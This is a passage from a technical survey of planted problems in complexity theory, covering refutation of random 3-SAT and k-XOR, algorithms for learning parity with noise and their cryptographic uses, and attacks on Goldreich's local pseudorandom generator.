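Allen and colleagues used k-XOR refutation to refute other random constraint satisfaction problems. For a 3-SAT formula and an assignment, each literal has value +1 if it is true and −1 if it is false. The share of clauses with each of the eight truth patterns depends on the averages, over the clauses, of seven quantities: the three literal values, their three pairwise products and the product of all three. Each average is the advantage of the assignment in a random 1-XOR, 2-XOR or 3-XOR system. If a refuter proves that all seven averages are close to 0 for every assignment, then the eight patterns are always about equally common, so every assignment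 violates about 1/8 of the clauses.

Handling single literals and pairs takes about n clauses. Three variables don't split into equal halves, so the refuter multiplies pairs of 3-XOR equations that share a variable. The shared variable cancels, leaving an equation on four variables. This gives on the order of m²/n products from m equations. Since 4-XOR needs about n² equations, m has to be about n^(3/2). *Easily refutable subformulas of large random 3CNF formulas* (Feige and Ofek, 2007) had already shown how to refute random 3-SAT with a constant times n^(3/2) clauses, though the refutation was not strong.

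Other constraints can be easier to refute. A distribution on truth patterns is t-wise uniform if any t literals behave like independent fair coins. Let t be the largest number for which some t-wise uniform distribution uses only patterns that satisfy the constraint. Allen and colleagues proved that about n^((t+1)/2) constraints are enough for polynomial-time refutation, up to logarithmic factors. With that many, the refuter can prove that under every assignment, the truth patterns across the formula's constraints are almost (t + 1)-wise uniform. An assignment that satisfied every constraint would produce only satisfying patterns, and their distribution cannot be that close to (t + 1)-wise uniform.

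Suppose each clause requires at least one true and one false literal. Then exactly one of the three pairs of literals in a satisfied clause agrees, while in a pairwise uniform distribution each pair agrees half the time. So t is 1, and about n clauses are enough for refutation. For ordinary 3-SAT, the patterns with an odd number of true literals form a pairwise uniform distribution, so t is 2 and the threshold is n^(3/2). In the terms of the previous section, t + 1 is the largest distribution complexity of any planting that satisfies all the constraints. Refutation therefore takes about as many constraints as finding the best-hidden assignment with the algorithm of Feldman, Perkins and Vempala.

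The theorem also disproved some assumptions in learning theory. Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz had assumed that, for any fixed c, large enough members of certain families of constraints are hard to refute with n^c random constraints. One of these families supports no 4-wise uniform distribution, so about n² constraints are enough to refute all its larger members. Kothari and colleagues note that later work mostly recovered the learning results from assumptions about k-SAT and k-XOR.

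They also proved a matching lower bound for sum-of-squares proofs. If the satisfying patterns support a t-wise uniform distribution with t ≥ 2, refuting a random instance with Δn constraints takes degree of order at least

n/(Δ^(2/(t−1)) · log Δ).

Constant degree is therefore enough only once the number of constraints reaches n^((t+1)/2), up to logarithmic factors. For 3-SAT with n = 10,000 and 100,000 clauses, n/Δ² is 100. Ignoring constants, this is also the Kikuchi level at which 3-XOR refutation starts to work.

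For 3-SAT, the bound is closely related to the hardness of parity equations. Each clause can be replaced by the equation that an odd number of its literals are true. Any assignment that meets the equation also satisfies the clause, so a sum-of-squares refutation of the clauses also refutes the equations, with at most a constant-factor increase in degree. As explained earlier, low-degree sum-of-squares proofs can't refute such random equations, so they can't refute the clauses either. Gaussian elimination can refute the equations, but this doesn't refute the clauses, because an assignment that makes exactly two literals in a clause true satisfies the clause and violates its equation.

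Pairwise uniformity is not an obstacle in the quantum version of the problem, where each constraint forbids a random direction in the state space of three quantum bits instead of one of eight patterns. A single constraint still allows a pairwise uniform state. But a random instance contains many pairs of constraints that share one quantum bit and do not commute, and no nearly pairwise uniform state comes close to satisfying both constraints in such a pair. *Strong Refutation for Random Quantum 3-SAT at Constant Density* (Chan and Xu, 2026) uses this fact to give a polynomial-time refuter that runs on an ordinary computer and needs only a constant times n constraints, so the quantum analogue of Feige's hypothesis is false.

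### Short proofs that are hard to find

Random 3-SAT formulas have short proofs of unsatisfiability at densities where nobody knows how to find them quickly. *Witnesses for non-satisfiability of dense random 3CNF formulas* (Feige, Kim and Ofek, 2006) showed that such proofs exist for formulas with at least a constant times n^1.4 clauses.

Their proofs combine an eigenvalue bound with parity. Suppose an assignment satisfies a clause whose literals have values s₁, s₂ and s₃. At least one of them is +1, so (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)(1 − s₃) = 0, which we can rearrange as

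s₁s₂s₃ = 1 − (s₁ + s₂ + s₃) + (s₁s₂ + s₁s₃ + s₂s₃).

Let s₁, s₂ and s₃ be the values of the three literals in a clause, with +1 for true and −1 for false. For a random formula with m = Δn clauses, a fast algorithm can prove that, under every assignment, the single values sᵢ and the pairwise products sᵢsⱼ each average at most about 1/√Δ in absolute value over the clauses. If an assignment satisfies the formula, the average of s₁s₂s₃ must then be close to 1, so all but about m/√Δ of the clauses have an odd number of true literals.

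The second ingredient is a collection of even covers, which are sets of clauses in which every variable appears an even number of times. When we multiply the parity equations of the clauses in a cover, all the variables cancel and only the signs remain. The product of the signs is wrong about half the time, and then no assignment gives every clause in the cover an odd number of true literals. If there are more disjoint covers with a wrong product than the m/√Δ exceptions allow, the formula is unsatisfiable.

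The exponent 1.4 follows from the length of the covers. Ignoring logarithms, the shortest covers have about n/Δ² clauses, so there is room for about mΔ²/n disjoint covers. This exceeds the number of permitted exceptions, m/√Δ, when Δ^2.5 is larger than n, which is equivalent to m being larger than n^1.4. With 10,000 variables and 400,000 clauses, the covers have about six clauses each, and there is room for about 64,000 of them, compared with about 63,000 permitted exceptions.

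Anyone given the list of covers can check it quickly. The known methods find it by searching among sets of about n/Δ² variables, which takes n^(O(n/Δ²)) steps. With n^1.4 clauses, n/Δ² is n^0.2, so the running time is more than polynomial.

For n = 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms except in the first two rows and the last, the picture for random 3-SAT is:

| Number of clauses | What starts there |
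|---|---|
| 43,000 | Formulas become unsatisfiable |
| 190,000 | Physics calculations predict short proofs of this kind |
| 400,000 | Short proofs exist by a theorem |
| 1,000,000 | Polynomial-time refutation |
| 11,000,000 | Efficient refutation by resolution |

The second row comes from *Witness of unsatisfiability for a random 3-satisfiability formula* (2013), which puts the limit at 19 clauses per variable. Most practical SAT solvers are based on resolution, the proof system in the last row. Feige and colleagues note that when a formula has well below n^(3/2) clauses, resolution proofs have superpolynomial length.

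These short proofs also limit which hardness assumptions are plausible. *Many Proof Complexity Generators Inside One Demi-Bits Generator* (2026) assumes that random k-SAT is hard to refute even for algorithms that receive a helpful hint. This is false for 3-SAT with n^1.4 clauses, because the list of covers can serve as the hint. But for a given number of clauses n^c, the assumption only has to hold for some large enough k.

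### Quantum speedups

The Kikuchi matrix can also detect a planted assignment in noisy k-XOR. If the hidden assignment has advantage ρ, the largest eigenvalue is at least about ρd. An ordinary computer can check for such an eigenvalue in about n^ℓ steps by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix.

*Quartic quantum speedups for planted inference* (Schmidhuber, O'Donnell and colleagues, 2024) gives a quantum algorithm that takes about n^(ℓ/4) steps and needs only about ℓ log n quantum bits, far fewer than the number of rows. A random quantum state has a squared overlap of about 1/n^ℓ with the leading eigenvector. Starting from such a state, amplitude amplification, the technique behind Grover's search algorithm, finds the eigenvector in about the square root of n^ℓ steps, or n^(ℓ/2). The new algorithm starts from a state built from the equations, which raises the squared overlap to about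 n^(−ℓ/2) and reduces the number of steps to about n^(ℓ/4). In the example with n = 10,000 and ℓ = 10, the fourth root of the number of rows is only about 2 × 10^8, but the proven running time includes an extra factor of n^k, which is 10^16 for 4-XOR.

*A Classical Quadratic Speedup for Planted kXOR* (Gupta, He and colleagues, 2025) then reduced the quantum advantage for large k with a faster classical algorithm. The algorithm treats the Kikuchi matrix as a graph and starts about n^(ℓ/2) random walks from the same vertex. By the birthday paradox, two of them probably end at the same vertex and so form a loop. The equations that the loop uses an odd number of times form an even cover. The product of their signs averages 0 under the null and ρ^s under the planted distribution, where s is the number of equations in the cover. The algorithm combines many covers because a single one provides little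 evidence.

This makes the quantum speedup quadratic for large constant k, but it remains quartic for small k such as 4. In October 2026, *The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages* (2026) still listed the maximum speedup as quartic. In *Hypergraph cycle enumeration for efficient inference of planted k-XOR with smooth trade-off*, Babakhani, Fontana and colleagues (2026) developed another classical method, based on cycles. It beats the Kikuchi method in some regimes, but they too conclude that the quartic speedup remains for large, very noisy instances.

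The speedup doesn't close the statistical-computational gap. Havlicek and colleagues point out that the quantum algorithms run faster at the same signal strength but don't achieve polynomial time where classical algorithms apparently can't. The speedup also doesn't carry over directly to refutation, because the special starting state is sure to overlap with the leading eigenvector only on typical planted instances. A failed search therefore doesn't prove that no large eigenvalue exists.

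### Planting as a proof of hardness

Planting can also show that properties of random graphs are hard to certify. A certifier for cuts takes any graph and outputs a correct upper bound on the fraction of edges that can run between the two groups when the vertices are split in two. Suppose someone can plant an unusually large cut in a random graph so that no fast algorithm detects it. Then no fast certifier can prove a bound below the planted value on most random graphs, because such a bound would show that the graph has no planted cut. This holds even if the largest cut in a random graph is much smaller than the planted one.

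For random graphs in which every vertex has d neighbours, the maker can start from a small graph H that also has d neighbours per vertex and has a large cut. The maker replaces each vertex of H with many copies and each edge with a random one-to-one matching between the two sets of copies. Putting every copy on the same side as its original gives a cut of the large graph with the same fraction of edges as the cut in H.

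The eigenvalues of H are also eigenvalues of the large graph, which could reveal the planting. To prevent this, H has to be a Ramanujan graph, meaning that all its eigenvalues except d lie between −2√(d − 1) and 2√(d − 1). The eigenvalues of a large random graph already fill this range, so those of H don't stand out. For d = 4, the eigenvalues of the random graph imply that at most about 93.3% of its edges can cross a cut. The conjecture is that if a Ramanujan graph has a cut with a larger fraction of its edges than any cut in a random graph, then it is hard to certify any upper bound below that fraction for random graphs.

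Better lower bounds therefore require Ramanujan graphs with larger cuts. Earlier computer searches had covered graphs with up to 10 vertices. Nagda, Thakurta and Raghavan (2025), in *AI as a research partner*, used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and keeps the best ones. AlphaEvolve found Ramanujan graphs with larger cuts, on up to 163 vertices, and the same method also improved the bounds for independent sets (sets of vertices with no edges between them). Together with new certification algorithms that people designed without AI, these results determine the apparent limits of fast certification to within the third decimal place. Anyone can check such a graph by computing its eigenvalues and counting the edges across the cut, but the hardness result still depends on the conjecture.

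## Learning a hidden parity from noisy samples

The parity equations in the previous sections each involved only a few variables. In learning parity with noise (LPN), which cryptographers use as a source of hardness, each equation involves about half of all the variables. The maker draws a secret string s of n random bits. Each sample consists of a fresh random n-bit vector a and a label. To produce the label, the maker computes the parity of the bits of s at the positions where a has a 1, then flips it with a fixed probability η below 1/2, called the noise rate. Under the null distribution, the labels are fair coin flips independent of the vectors.

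A planted clique becomes easy to find once it is large enough, and a planted assignment once there are enough clauses. Extra samples help less in LPN, where no known algorithm finds the secret in polynomial time at a constant noise rate, however many samples it gets.

### Gaussian elimination under noise

Without noise, each sample is a linear equation modulo 2. For n = 512, 522 random equations have a unique solution with probability about 99.9%, and Gaussian elimination finds it in roughly 512³ (134 million) bit operations.

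Elimination works by adding equations together. If the labels of two vectors are correct, their sum is the correct label for the sum of the vectors. With a noise rate of 1/8, however, the sum is wrong whenever exactly one of the two labels is wrong, which happens 22% of the time. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, show that a sum of r labels is correct with probability

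1/2 + (1 − 2η)^r / 2.

A sum of ten labels is correct with probability 52.8%. Elimination on 512 equations expresses each bit of the secret as a sum of about 256 labels. Such a sum is correct with probability 1/2 + 2^(−107), so the output is almost no better than random guessing.

The samples still determine the secret, because the true secret agrees with about 7/8 of the labels while any other string agrees with about half. Each noisy label carries about 0.46 bits of information, so roughly 1,120 samples are enough in principle. But finding the secret by brute force means trying 2^512 strings.

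Guessing which equations are clean is much faster. The solver picks 512 equations from a large pool, solves them as if they had no errors, and checks the answer against the other samples. All 512 labels are correct with probability (7/8)^512, or about 2^(−99), so this takes about 2^99 attempts, which is far fewer than 2^512 but still infeasible.

In general, the number of attempts is 2^(O(ηn)), which is polynomial if η is of order log n/n, so the problem is easy when the noise is this low. With n = 512 and a noise rate of 1/√n, or 4.4%, about one attempt in 2^33 succeeds, and ordinary computers can make that many attempts.

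### The Blum–Kalai–Wasserman algorithm

Blum and colleagues found a way to add far fewer labels by using far more samples. For n = 512, the algorithm can cut each vector into six blocks of about 85 bits and proceed as follows:

1. Sort the samples into groups that have the same last block.
2. In each group, pick one sample at random, add it to all the others, and discard it. The last block of every remaining vector is now zero. With two blocks of four bits, for example, 1011 0110 and 0111 0110 add up to 1100 0000.
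3. Do the same for the next block from the end, until only the first block can be nonzero. After five rounds, each vector is a sum of 32 original ones.
4. Look for the vector 1000…0. The sum of its 32 labels is a guess at the first bit of the secret.
5. Repeat everything with new samples and take a majority vote. Shifting the positions gives the other bits.

The choice of which vectors to add doesn't depend on the labels, so the label errors remain independent and the formula above applies. Each round loses at most one vector per group, or about 2^86 vectors. A run that starts with 6 · 2^86 samples therefore ends with at least 2^86, and 1000…0 is among them about 63% of the time.

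A sum of 32 labels is correct with probability only 0.50005, so the vote needs around two billion runs and about 2^120 samples in total. At this size, guessing clean equations takes less computation. This version of the algorithm is easy to analyse but wasteful, because each run discards all but one of the vectors left at the end.

Using more blocks makes each block shorter and reduces the samples needed per run, but each extra block doubles the number of labels in a sum. Blum and colleagues use (log₂ n)/2 blocks of 2n/log₂ n bits. Each sum then contains about √n/2 labels, so voting multiplies the running time by 2^(O(√n)), which is small compared with the number of samples in a single run. The total time is 2^(O(n/log n)), which for large n is less than the exponential time that guessing takes at any constant noise rate.

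Much shorter sums exist, but nobody knows how to find them quickly. Blum and colleagues point out that a fast algorithm for finding nearly the smallest set of vectors with a given sum could be used to solve LPN in time 2^(O(√n)).

Vadim Lyubashevsky's 2005 version needs only n^(1+ε) samples, for any constant ε > 0. It makes new samples by adding random groups of about n/log n original ones. There are so many possible groups that the sums behave almost like fresh random vectors, but their labels are much noisier. *Exploration is Harder than Prediction* (2024) gives the running time of the original algorithm with a blocks as at most about

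δ^(−C·2^a) · 2^(Cn/a),

where the noise rate is 1/2 − δ and C is a constant. For the new samples, δ is about 2^(−n/log n), up to a constant in the exponent. The first factor then limits a to about log log n, so the time rises to 2^(O(n/log log n)).

The Blum–Kalai–Wasserman algorithm also shows that a statistical query bound can fail even when there is noise. Any two different parities are uncorrelated on random inputs, so for n = 512 a statistical query algorithm needs either 2^169 queries or an error tolerance below 2^(−169). The Blum–Kalai–Wasserman algorithm uses about 2^120 samples. It avoids the bound because it looks for individual samples with matching blocks, while statistical queries return only averages. If the secret depends only on the first c · log n · log log n bits, for a suitable constant c, the algorithm runs in polynomial time, which no statistical query algorithm can do.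 Blum and colleagues describe it as a form of Gaussian elimination on blocks instead of single bits, so Gaussian elimination, the usual exception to these lower bounds, still partly works under constant noise.

### Secrets with few ones

Suppose now that the solver knows the secret has only k ones, so the label depends on k of the n bits. There are about n^k/k! candidates, and the number of samples needed to determine the right one in principle grows only like k log n. For n = 512 and k = 6, there are about 2.4 × 10^13 candidates, and about 100 samples at noise rate 1/8 are enough in principle.

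Even without noise, this problem is hard if samples are scarce. A system of 100 noiseless equations in 512 unknowns has at least 2^412 solutions, and elimination doesn't identify the solution with six ones. According to *On learning k-parities with and without noise* (2015), the fastest algorithm then known for O(k log n) samples took about as many steps as there are sets of k/2 positions. Such an algorithm can look for two of these sets whose parities add up to the labels. For n = 512 and k = 6, there are about 22 million sets of three positions.

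With noise, statistical query algorithms need time n^(Ω(k)), because the candidate parities are uncorrelated with one another. Gregory Valiant's 2012 algorithm takes about n^(0.8k) steps, even if the noise rate is close to 1/2. It splits the secret into halves. For each set of k/2 positions, it forms a column containing the parity of those positions in each sample. If two sets together make up the secret, the sum of their columns agrees with the labels on a fraction 1 − η of the samples. For other pairs, the sum agrees with the labels on about half.

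Comparing all pairs of the n^(k/2) columns would again take n^k steps. Valiant's method instead writes the columns as +1s and −1s, multiplies each column by a random sign, and adds them in groups of about n^(k/6). It then compares the n^(k/3) group sums by matrix multiplication. About n^(k/3) samples make the matching pair stand out from the other pairs in its groups. The matrices have side n^(k/3), so the time is n^(ωk/3), where ω is the matrix multiplication exponent. The 2012 bound on ω gives n^(0.8k), and the 2026 bound of 9/4 lowers this to n^(0.75k).

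A simpler method in *Algorithms for Sparse LPN and LSPN Against Low-noise* (2024) picks k log k positions at random and runs the Blum–Kalai–Wasserman algorithm on those positions alone, repeating until the chosen positions include all k that matter. Each attempt takes 2^(O(k)) steps, and the total is about (n/(k log k))^k, which improves on trying all the candidates by a factor of about (log k)^k.

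Neural networks can also learn sparse parities. In experiments in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), a wide variety of networks found the k relevant positions when trained by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after each small batch of samples. The training method did not use the fact that the secret was sparse. The number of steps was close to n^(Ω(k)), the statistical query lower bound for gradient descent on any architecture at a constant noise level.

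For most of training, the error stays near that of guessing, and then it drops suddenly. But the weights on the relevant positions grow steadily throughout, so the network isn't just finding them by random search. With few samples, some networks showed grokking, meaning they fitted the training data long before they predicted new samples correctly.

### Equations with few variables

Sparse parities are easy to confuse with sparse equations, where each vector a has only k ones but the secret is an ordinary random string. With k = 3, this is noisy 3-XOR. More generally, in noisy k-LIN, each sample is a linear equation in k of the n variables modulo a prime p, and with some fixed probability the maker replaces the right-hand side with a random value. Cryptographers often call this sparse LPN.

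| Problem | Ones in each vector | Ones in the secret | Known algorithms at constant noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPN | about n/2 | about n/2 | 2^(O(n/log n)) steps |
| Sparse parity | about n/2 | k | about n^(0.8k) steps |
| Noisy k-LIN with p = 2 | k | about n/2 | polynomial time for fixed k, given about n^(k/2) equations |

The abbreviation k-LPN makes the confusion worse. *On learning k-parities with and without noise* uses it for the version with a sparse secret, while *Near-Optimal Time-Sparsity Trade-Offs for Solving Noisy Linear Equations* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2024) uses it for the version with sparse equations.

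The last row of the table reflects the refutation methods for k-XOR in the previous section. A simple method also works with n^(1.01k) equations. Every set of k variables then appears many times, so a majority vote for each set removes the noise, and Gaussian elimination solves the resulting equations.

Bangachev and colleagues showed that ordinary LPN reduces to the version with sparse equations. They fix a public table with n rows of L bits, where L is k log n divided by some smaller factors. For each dense vector, a fast procedure finds k rows of the table that add up to it. The parity of the dense vector with the old secret is then the sum of k bits of a new, n-bit secret, which consists of the parities of the table's rows with the old one. The label stays correct or incorrect as before, so the noise rate doesn't change. (Adding a known random string to the new secret makes it uniformly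 random.)

If solving LPN with L bits takes 2^(Ω(L/log L)) steps, then solving sparse equations takes n^k steps, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, even with unlimited samples. The result requires k to grow slightly faster than (log log n)², so it doesn't apply to 3-XOR.

### Search and decision

The search version of LPN is to find the secret, and the decision version is to tell the samples from the null distribution. The two are equivalent, and the proof is much easier than for planted clique. To find the first bit of s, we guess a value g for it and flip a coin for each sample. On heads, we flip the first bit of a and add g to the label. If g is right, the new label is still the parity of the new vector, apart from the original noise, so the samples look planted. If g is wrong, the label is off by the outcome of the coin, which is independent of the new vector, so the labels become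 uniformly random.

A decision algorithm can therefore check each bit of the secret. If the algorithm is only slightly better than guessing, the solver runs it on many fresh sets of samples. Bangachev and colleagues cite a similar result for sparse equations, in which the search version needs on the order of m^(1+2/k) equations if the decision algorithm uses m.

### Evidence of hardness and uses in cryptography

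The main reason to believe LPN is hard is that the algorithms have barely improved. In June 2026, *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN* (Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues) still listed these as the best known running times: 2^(O(ηn)), Blum, Kalai and Wasserman's 2^(O(n/log n)), and Lyubashevsky's 2^(O(n/log log n)).

Researchers have also tried to base the hardness of LPN on that of its worst-case version, the nearest codeword problem, in which an adversary chooses both the vectors and the errors. Earlier reductions add together random groups of the given equations so that the resulting vectors look random. This requires groups of about n/log n equations, which pushes the noise rate close to 1/2, too high for public-key encryption.

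The new reduction uses smaller groups, whose sums only have to look random to the LPN solver. If they do, the solver can decode the original equations, at least when their errors are random. Otherwise, the solver can be turned into a test that detects noisy codewords of a related code, called the dual code. The reduction works for any noise rate n^(−α) with α between 0 and 1, including the n^(−1/2) that public-key encryption needs. But it assumes that there is no pair of fast algorithms such that, for every code, either the first decodes it or the second detects noisy codewords of its dual. Aggarwal and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has studied this assumption independently.

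Aggarwal, Gupta and Li (2026), in *Hardness Amplification for (Sparse) LPN*, show that a solver that works on a small share of instances can be used to solve nearly all smaller, less noisy ones. They combine the instance to be solved with k − 1 others that they generate, concatenating the k vectors and adding the k labels. Ten instances with 100-bit secrets and 1% noise, for example, become one instance with a 1,000-bit secret and 9.1% noise. If a solver succeeds on a fraction ε of the large instances, repeating this with newly generated instances solves all but a fraction δ of the small ones, where k is of order (1/δ) · log(1/ε). Because the large and small instances differ in size and noise, the result doesn't show that all instances of one size are equally hard.

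The simplest application is encryption between two people who share s. The sender encodes the message with an error-correcting code, adds a noisy parity to each bit, and sends the result with the random vectors. The receiver subtracts the parities and corrects the flipped bits. LPN with constant noise also gives lightweight authentication protocols, since computing a parity takes little hardware.

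Public-key encryption based on noisy parities usually needs a noise rate of about n^(−1/2). In Michael Alekhnovich's 2003 scheme, the error left after decryption is the parity of the overlap between two noise vectors, so decryption is reliable only if they overlap in few places. Lower noise makes the hidden parity easier to find, so n has to be larger. At noise rate n^(−1/2), guessing a set of clean equations takes about 2^33 attempts for n = 512 and 2^145 for n = 10,000. Sparse equations have other uses, including public-key encryption and program obfuscation.

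### Attacks from 2025 and 2026

A few cryptographic schemes rely on noise rates as low as (log n)²/n. *Decoding Balanced Linear Codes With Preprocessing* (2025) gives an attack at that rate, but the attacker must first do a very long computation on the vectors alone. The attack matters for schemes that use the same vectors for a long time, though it doesn't break schemes that generate new ones each time. It also rules out security against attackers who start with arbitrary advice about the vectors.

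In *Spectral Method attacks Sparse LWE, Sparse LPN and Beyond*, Agrawal, Bagchi and Kumar (2026) extend the Kikuchi method to sparse equations with a larger modulus q. They also give a simpler attack, which chooses ℓ variables, keeps only the equations that involve no other variables, and tries all q^ℓ assignments to the chosen ones. With 1,000 variables, three per equation, q = 11 and ℓ = 10, this attack takes about 92 million equations and 26 billion assignments, ignoring constants.

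The subexponential 3-SAT algorithms of October 2026 don't help with ordinary LPN. Writing n dense parity equations as a 3-SAT formula takes close to n² variables, so they run far slower on it than the Blum–Kalai–Wasserman algorithm does on the original problem.

AI systems have also produced results on related problems. In August 2026, OpenAI proved that it is NP-hard to approximate the distance from a point to a lattice within a factor of a certain power of the dimension. The cryptographer Chris Peikert explains in Security Cryptography Whatever's *AI Lattice Proofs with Chris Peikert* (2026) that the proof first shows hardness for the nearest codeword problem. The result concerns worst-case instances, so it neither attacks LPN nor shows that random instances are hard.

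In November, NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reported a quantum attack on lattice-based encryption, which relies on a relative of LPN with a larger modulus and small errors in every equation. The attack would need more qubits than there are atoms in the observable universe. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed separate weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). The companies wrote that these weaknesses don't affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency, and did not mention LPN.

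## Goldreich's local generator and encryption from planted structure

In LPN, random label flips hide the secret. Goldreich's *Candidate One-Way Functions Based on Expander Graphs* (2000) proposed a function that hides its input without random noise. Each output bit depends on only a few input bits, so evaluating the function takes very little computation. Finding an input that produces a given output is another planted problem.

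### The construction

The function's input, called the seed, is a secret string of n random bits. The function has two public parts, a fixed rule P, called the predicate, that turns k bits into one bit, and a list of m tuples that each name k different positions in the seed. The tuples form a hypergraph, a generalisation of a graph in which an edge can join more than two vertices. Output bit i is the value of P on the seed bits at the positions in tuple i.

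Goldreich took m = n and conjectured that the function is one-way, meaning easy to compute but infeasible to invert. Later researchers took m larger than n and conjectured that the function is also a pseudorandom generator, meaning that no fast algorithm can tell its output from m coin flips. The stretch is usually given as the exponent s in m = n^s.

The standard small example is the predicate x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄x₅ modulo 2. It belongs to a family that Cook and colleagues (2009) studied, in which the last two inputs enter as a product and the others as a parity. With the eight-bit seed 10110100, four tuples give these outputs:

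| Positions | Calculation | Output | Parity of the first three bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 7, 4, 1, 6 | 0 + 0 + 1 + 1·1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3, 5, 8, 4, 2 | 1 + 0 + 0 + 1·0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 6, 3, 8, 5 | 1 + 1 + 1 + 0·0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4, 8, 6, 7, 3 | 1 + 0 + 1 + 0·1 | 0 | 0 |

An attacker sees the positions and the outputs. The first row becomes the equation x₂ + x₇ + x₄ + x₁x₆ = 0, a constraint on five unknown bits. The m equations form a CSP, and the seed is a planted assignment that satisfies all of them. Under the null distribution, the right-hand sides are coin flips. There are only 2^n seeds, so a random string of n + 40 bits is a possible output with probability at most 2^(−40). An attacker with unlimited time can therefore detect the planted structure as soon as the output is slightly longer than the seed.

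Breaking the generator is the detection task, and inverting the function is the recovery task. The two are linked because a local generator with polynomial stretch exists if Goldreich's function is one-way, according to *Improved Search-to-Decision Reduction for Random Local Functions* (2025).

### Attacks on the predicate

If P is a parity, Gaussian elimination finds the seed from about n outputs, so P has to be nonlinear. In the example, the product x₄x₅ has the same role as the noise in LPN.

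The predicate also shouldn't be correlated with a small group of inputs. For instance, the majority of five bits equals any given one of them with probability 11/16. A majority vote can then recover the hidden bits, as in planted 3-SAT, using on the order of n log n outputs. If the predicate is correlated with the sum of two inputs, spectral methods work as in community detection, and a 2009 attack needs only a constant times n outputs.

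A predicate is t-resilient if fixing any t of its inputs leaves the output balanced. *Time-Space Tradeoffs for Distinguishing Distributions and Applications to Security of Goldreich's PRG* (2020) describes resilience as a necessary condition for security when the output has n^(Ω(t)) bits. The example predicate is 2-resilient, because fixing any two inputs leaves at least one of x₁, x₂ and x₃ free. Fixing all three unbalances the output, because x₄x₅ is 0 with probability 3/4, and the output then equals x₁ + x₂ + x₃. An attacker can therefore treat the output as a noisy 3-XOR instance with a quarter of the labels wrong.

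The simplest way to use this is to look for two outputs with the same first three positions. Their parities cancel, so the sum of the two outputs is 0 with probability 5/8 instead of 1/2. With n = 1,000 and n^(3/2) (about 31,600) outputs, there are on average three such pairs. Ten times as many outputs give about 300 pairs, and the excess of zeros is more than four standard deviations. The same argument applies to any predicate that is correlated with a parity of r inputs but not with fewer. *Linear Programming Relaxations for Goldreich's Generators over Non-Binary Alphabets* (2014) gives the general threshold as a constant times n^(r/2) outputs.

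Another attack, linearisation, exploits low algebraic degree. The example predicate has degree 2, so the attacker can treat every product of two seed bits as a separate unknown and solve for them by Gaussian elimination. For n = 1,000 there are 500,500 unknowns, and the attack needs about as many outputs. For a predicate of degree d, it needs about n^d/d! outputs. In the example, this attack is weaker than the one that needs about n^(3/2) outputs, because it needs more of them.

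High degree alone isn't enough to stop linearisation. Suppose the nonlinear part is a long product z₁z₂⋯z_j, so that an output y equals a parity L plus this product. Multiplying the equation by 1 + z₁ removes the product, since (1 + z₁)z₁ = 0 modulo 2, and leaves

(1 + z₁)(y + L) = 0,

which has degree 2 however long the product was. The attacker can linearise this equation instead. *Improved Search-to-Decision Reduction for Random Local Functions* credits Applebaum and Lovett with showing that all predicates of this kind fail at n^2.01 outputs. A good predicate must therefore have no low-degree polynomial that vanishes whenever the predicate outputs 0, or whenever it outputs 1. Applebaum and Lovett proposed XOR-MAJ as a challenge, which adds the parity of some inputs to the majority of others.

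*On the Common Bias of Majorities* (D'Antona, Méaux and Ünal, 2026) gives a polynomial-time attack that inverts generators of the XOR-MAJ type, though with a small success probability. The attack requires the majority to cover a number of inputs proportional to n, so it doesn't apply to predicates of constant size.

### How much stretch is safe

For the example predicate on a random hypergraph, researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm breaks the generator when m is at most n^(1.5−ε). Linear tests and semidefinite programs provably fail to break it for up to n^1.499 outputs. For larger stretch, the predicate needs more inputs. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) states the general conjecture that for every constant s > 1, some predicate of constant size gives a secure generator with n^s output bits.

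*Time-Space Tradeoffs for Distinguishing Distributions and Applications to Security of Goldreich's PRG* proves unconditionally that if the predicate is t-resilient for t above 36, an attacker who reads the output once and stores at most n^ε bits can't distinguish the output from random bits. This holds for outputs of up to about n^(Ω(t)) bits.

"Safe" in the conjectures means safe against polynomial-time attacks, and slower attacks can still be practical. If the example predicate is used with a 1,000-bit seed and n^1.4 (about 15,800) outputs, an attacker can guess 32 seed bits and easily try all 2^32 possibilities. About 6% of the products contain a guessed bit, and those equations become linear, because x₄x₅ becomes 0 or x₅ once x₄ is known. That gives about 1,000 linear equations, roughly as many as there are unknowns. Elimination then determines most of the seed, and the attacker can detect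 a wrong guess by checking the result against the unused equations.

In general, this attack takes about 2^(n^(2−s)/2) attempts. At s = 1.4, the seed must be about 10,000 bits long for the attack to take 2^128 attempts. *Revisiting the Concrete Security of Goldreich's Pseudorandom Generator* (2021) improves on earlier attacks of this type by choosing guesses that determine as many other bits as possible. It concludes that the attacks considerably reduce confidence in the generator's efficiency for small seeds.

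For very long seeds, algorithms based on the Kikuchi matrices used to refute k-XOR are faster. With n^1.4 outputs, they need a level of about n^0.2, so they take n^(O(n^0.2)) steps. In *Solving Random Planted CSPs Below the n^(k/2) Threshold*, Basu, Hsieh and colleagues give a family of algorithms for planted CSPs with any predicate.

### The choice of hypergraph

Goldreich's title refers to expander graphs. A hypergraph expands if the tuples of every small group of outputs overlap little, so that the number of different seed bits they contain is close to the sum of their sizes. For years, researchers conjectured that the generator is secure on every good expander.

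In *Expanding Codes with Polynomial Stretch*, Hair and Sahai (2026) disproved this for XOR-MAJ with tuples of constant size and a polynomially long output. A simpler version of their idea, for parities, uses a plane over a finite field. Each seed bit corresponds to a random line in the plane, and each point of the plane has an output bit, which is the parity of the seed bits for the lines through that point. Only one line passes through any two points, so small groups of outputs share few seed bits. But each line is the solution set of a linear equation, so the complete output is the table of values of a polynomial of limited degree. The attacker arranges the output in a matrix that is zero for every such table. Each wrong bit raises the rank of this matrix by at most one, while a random string gives it a high rank with overwhelming probability.

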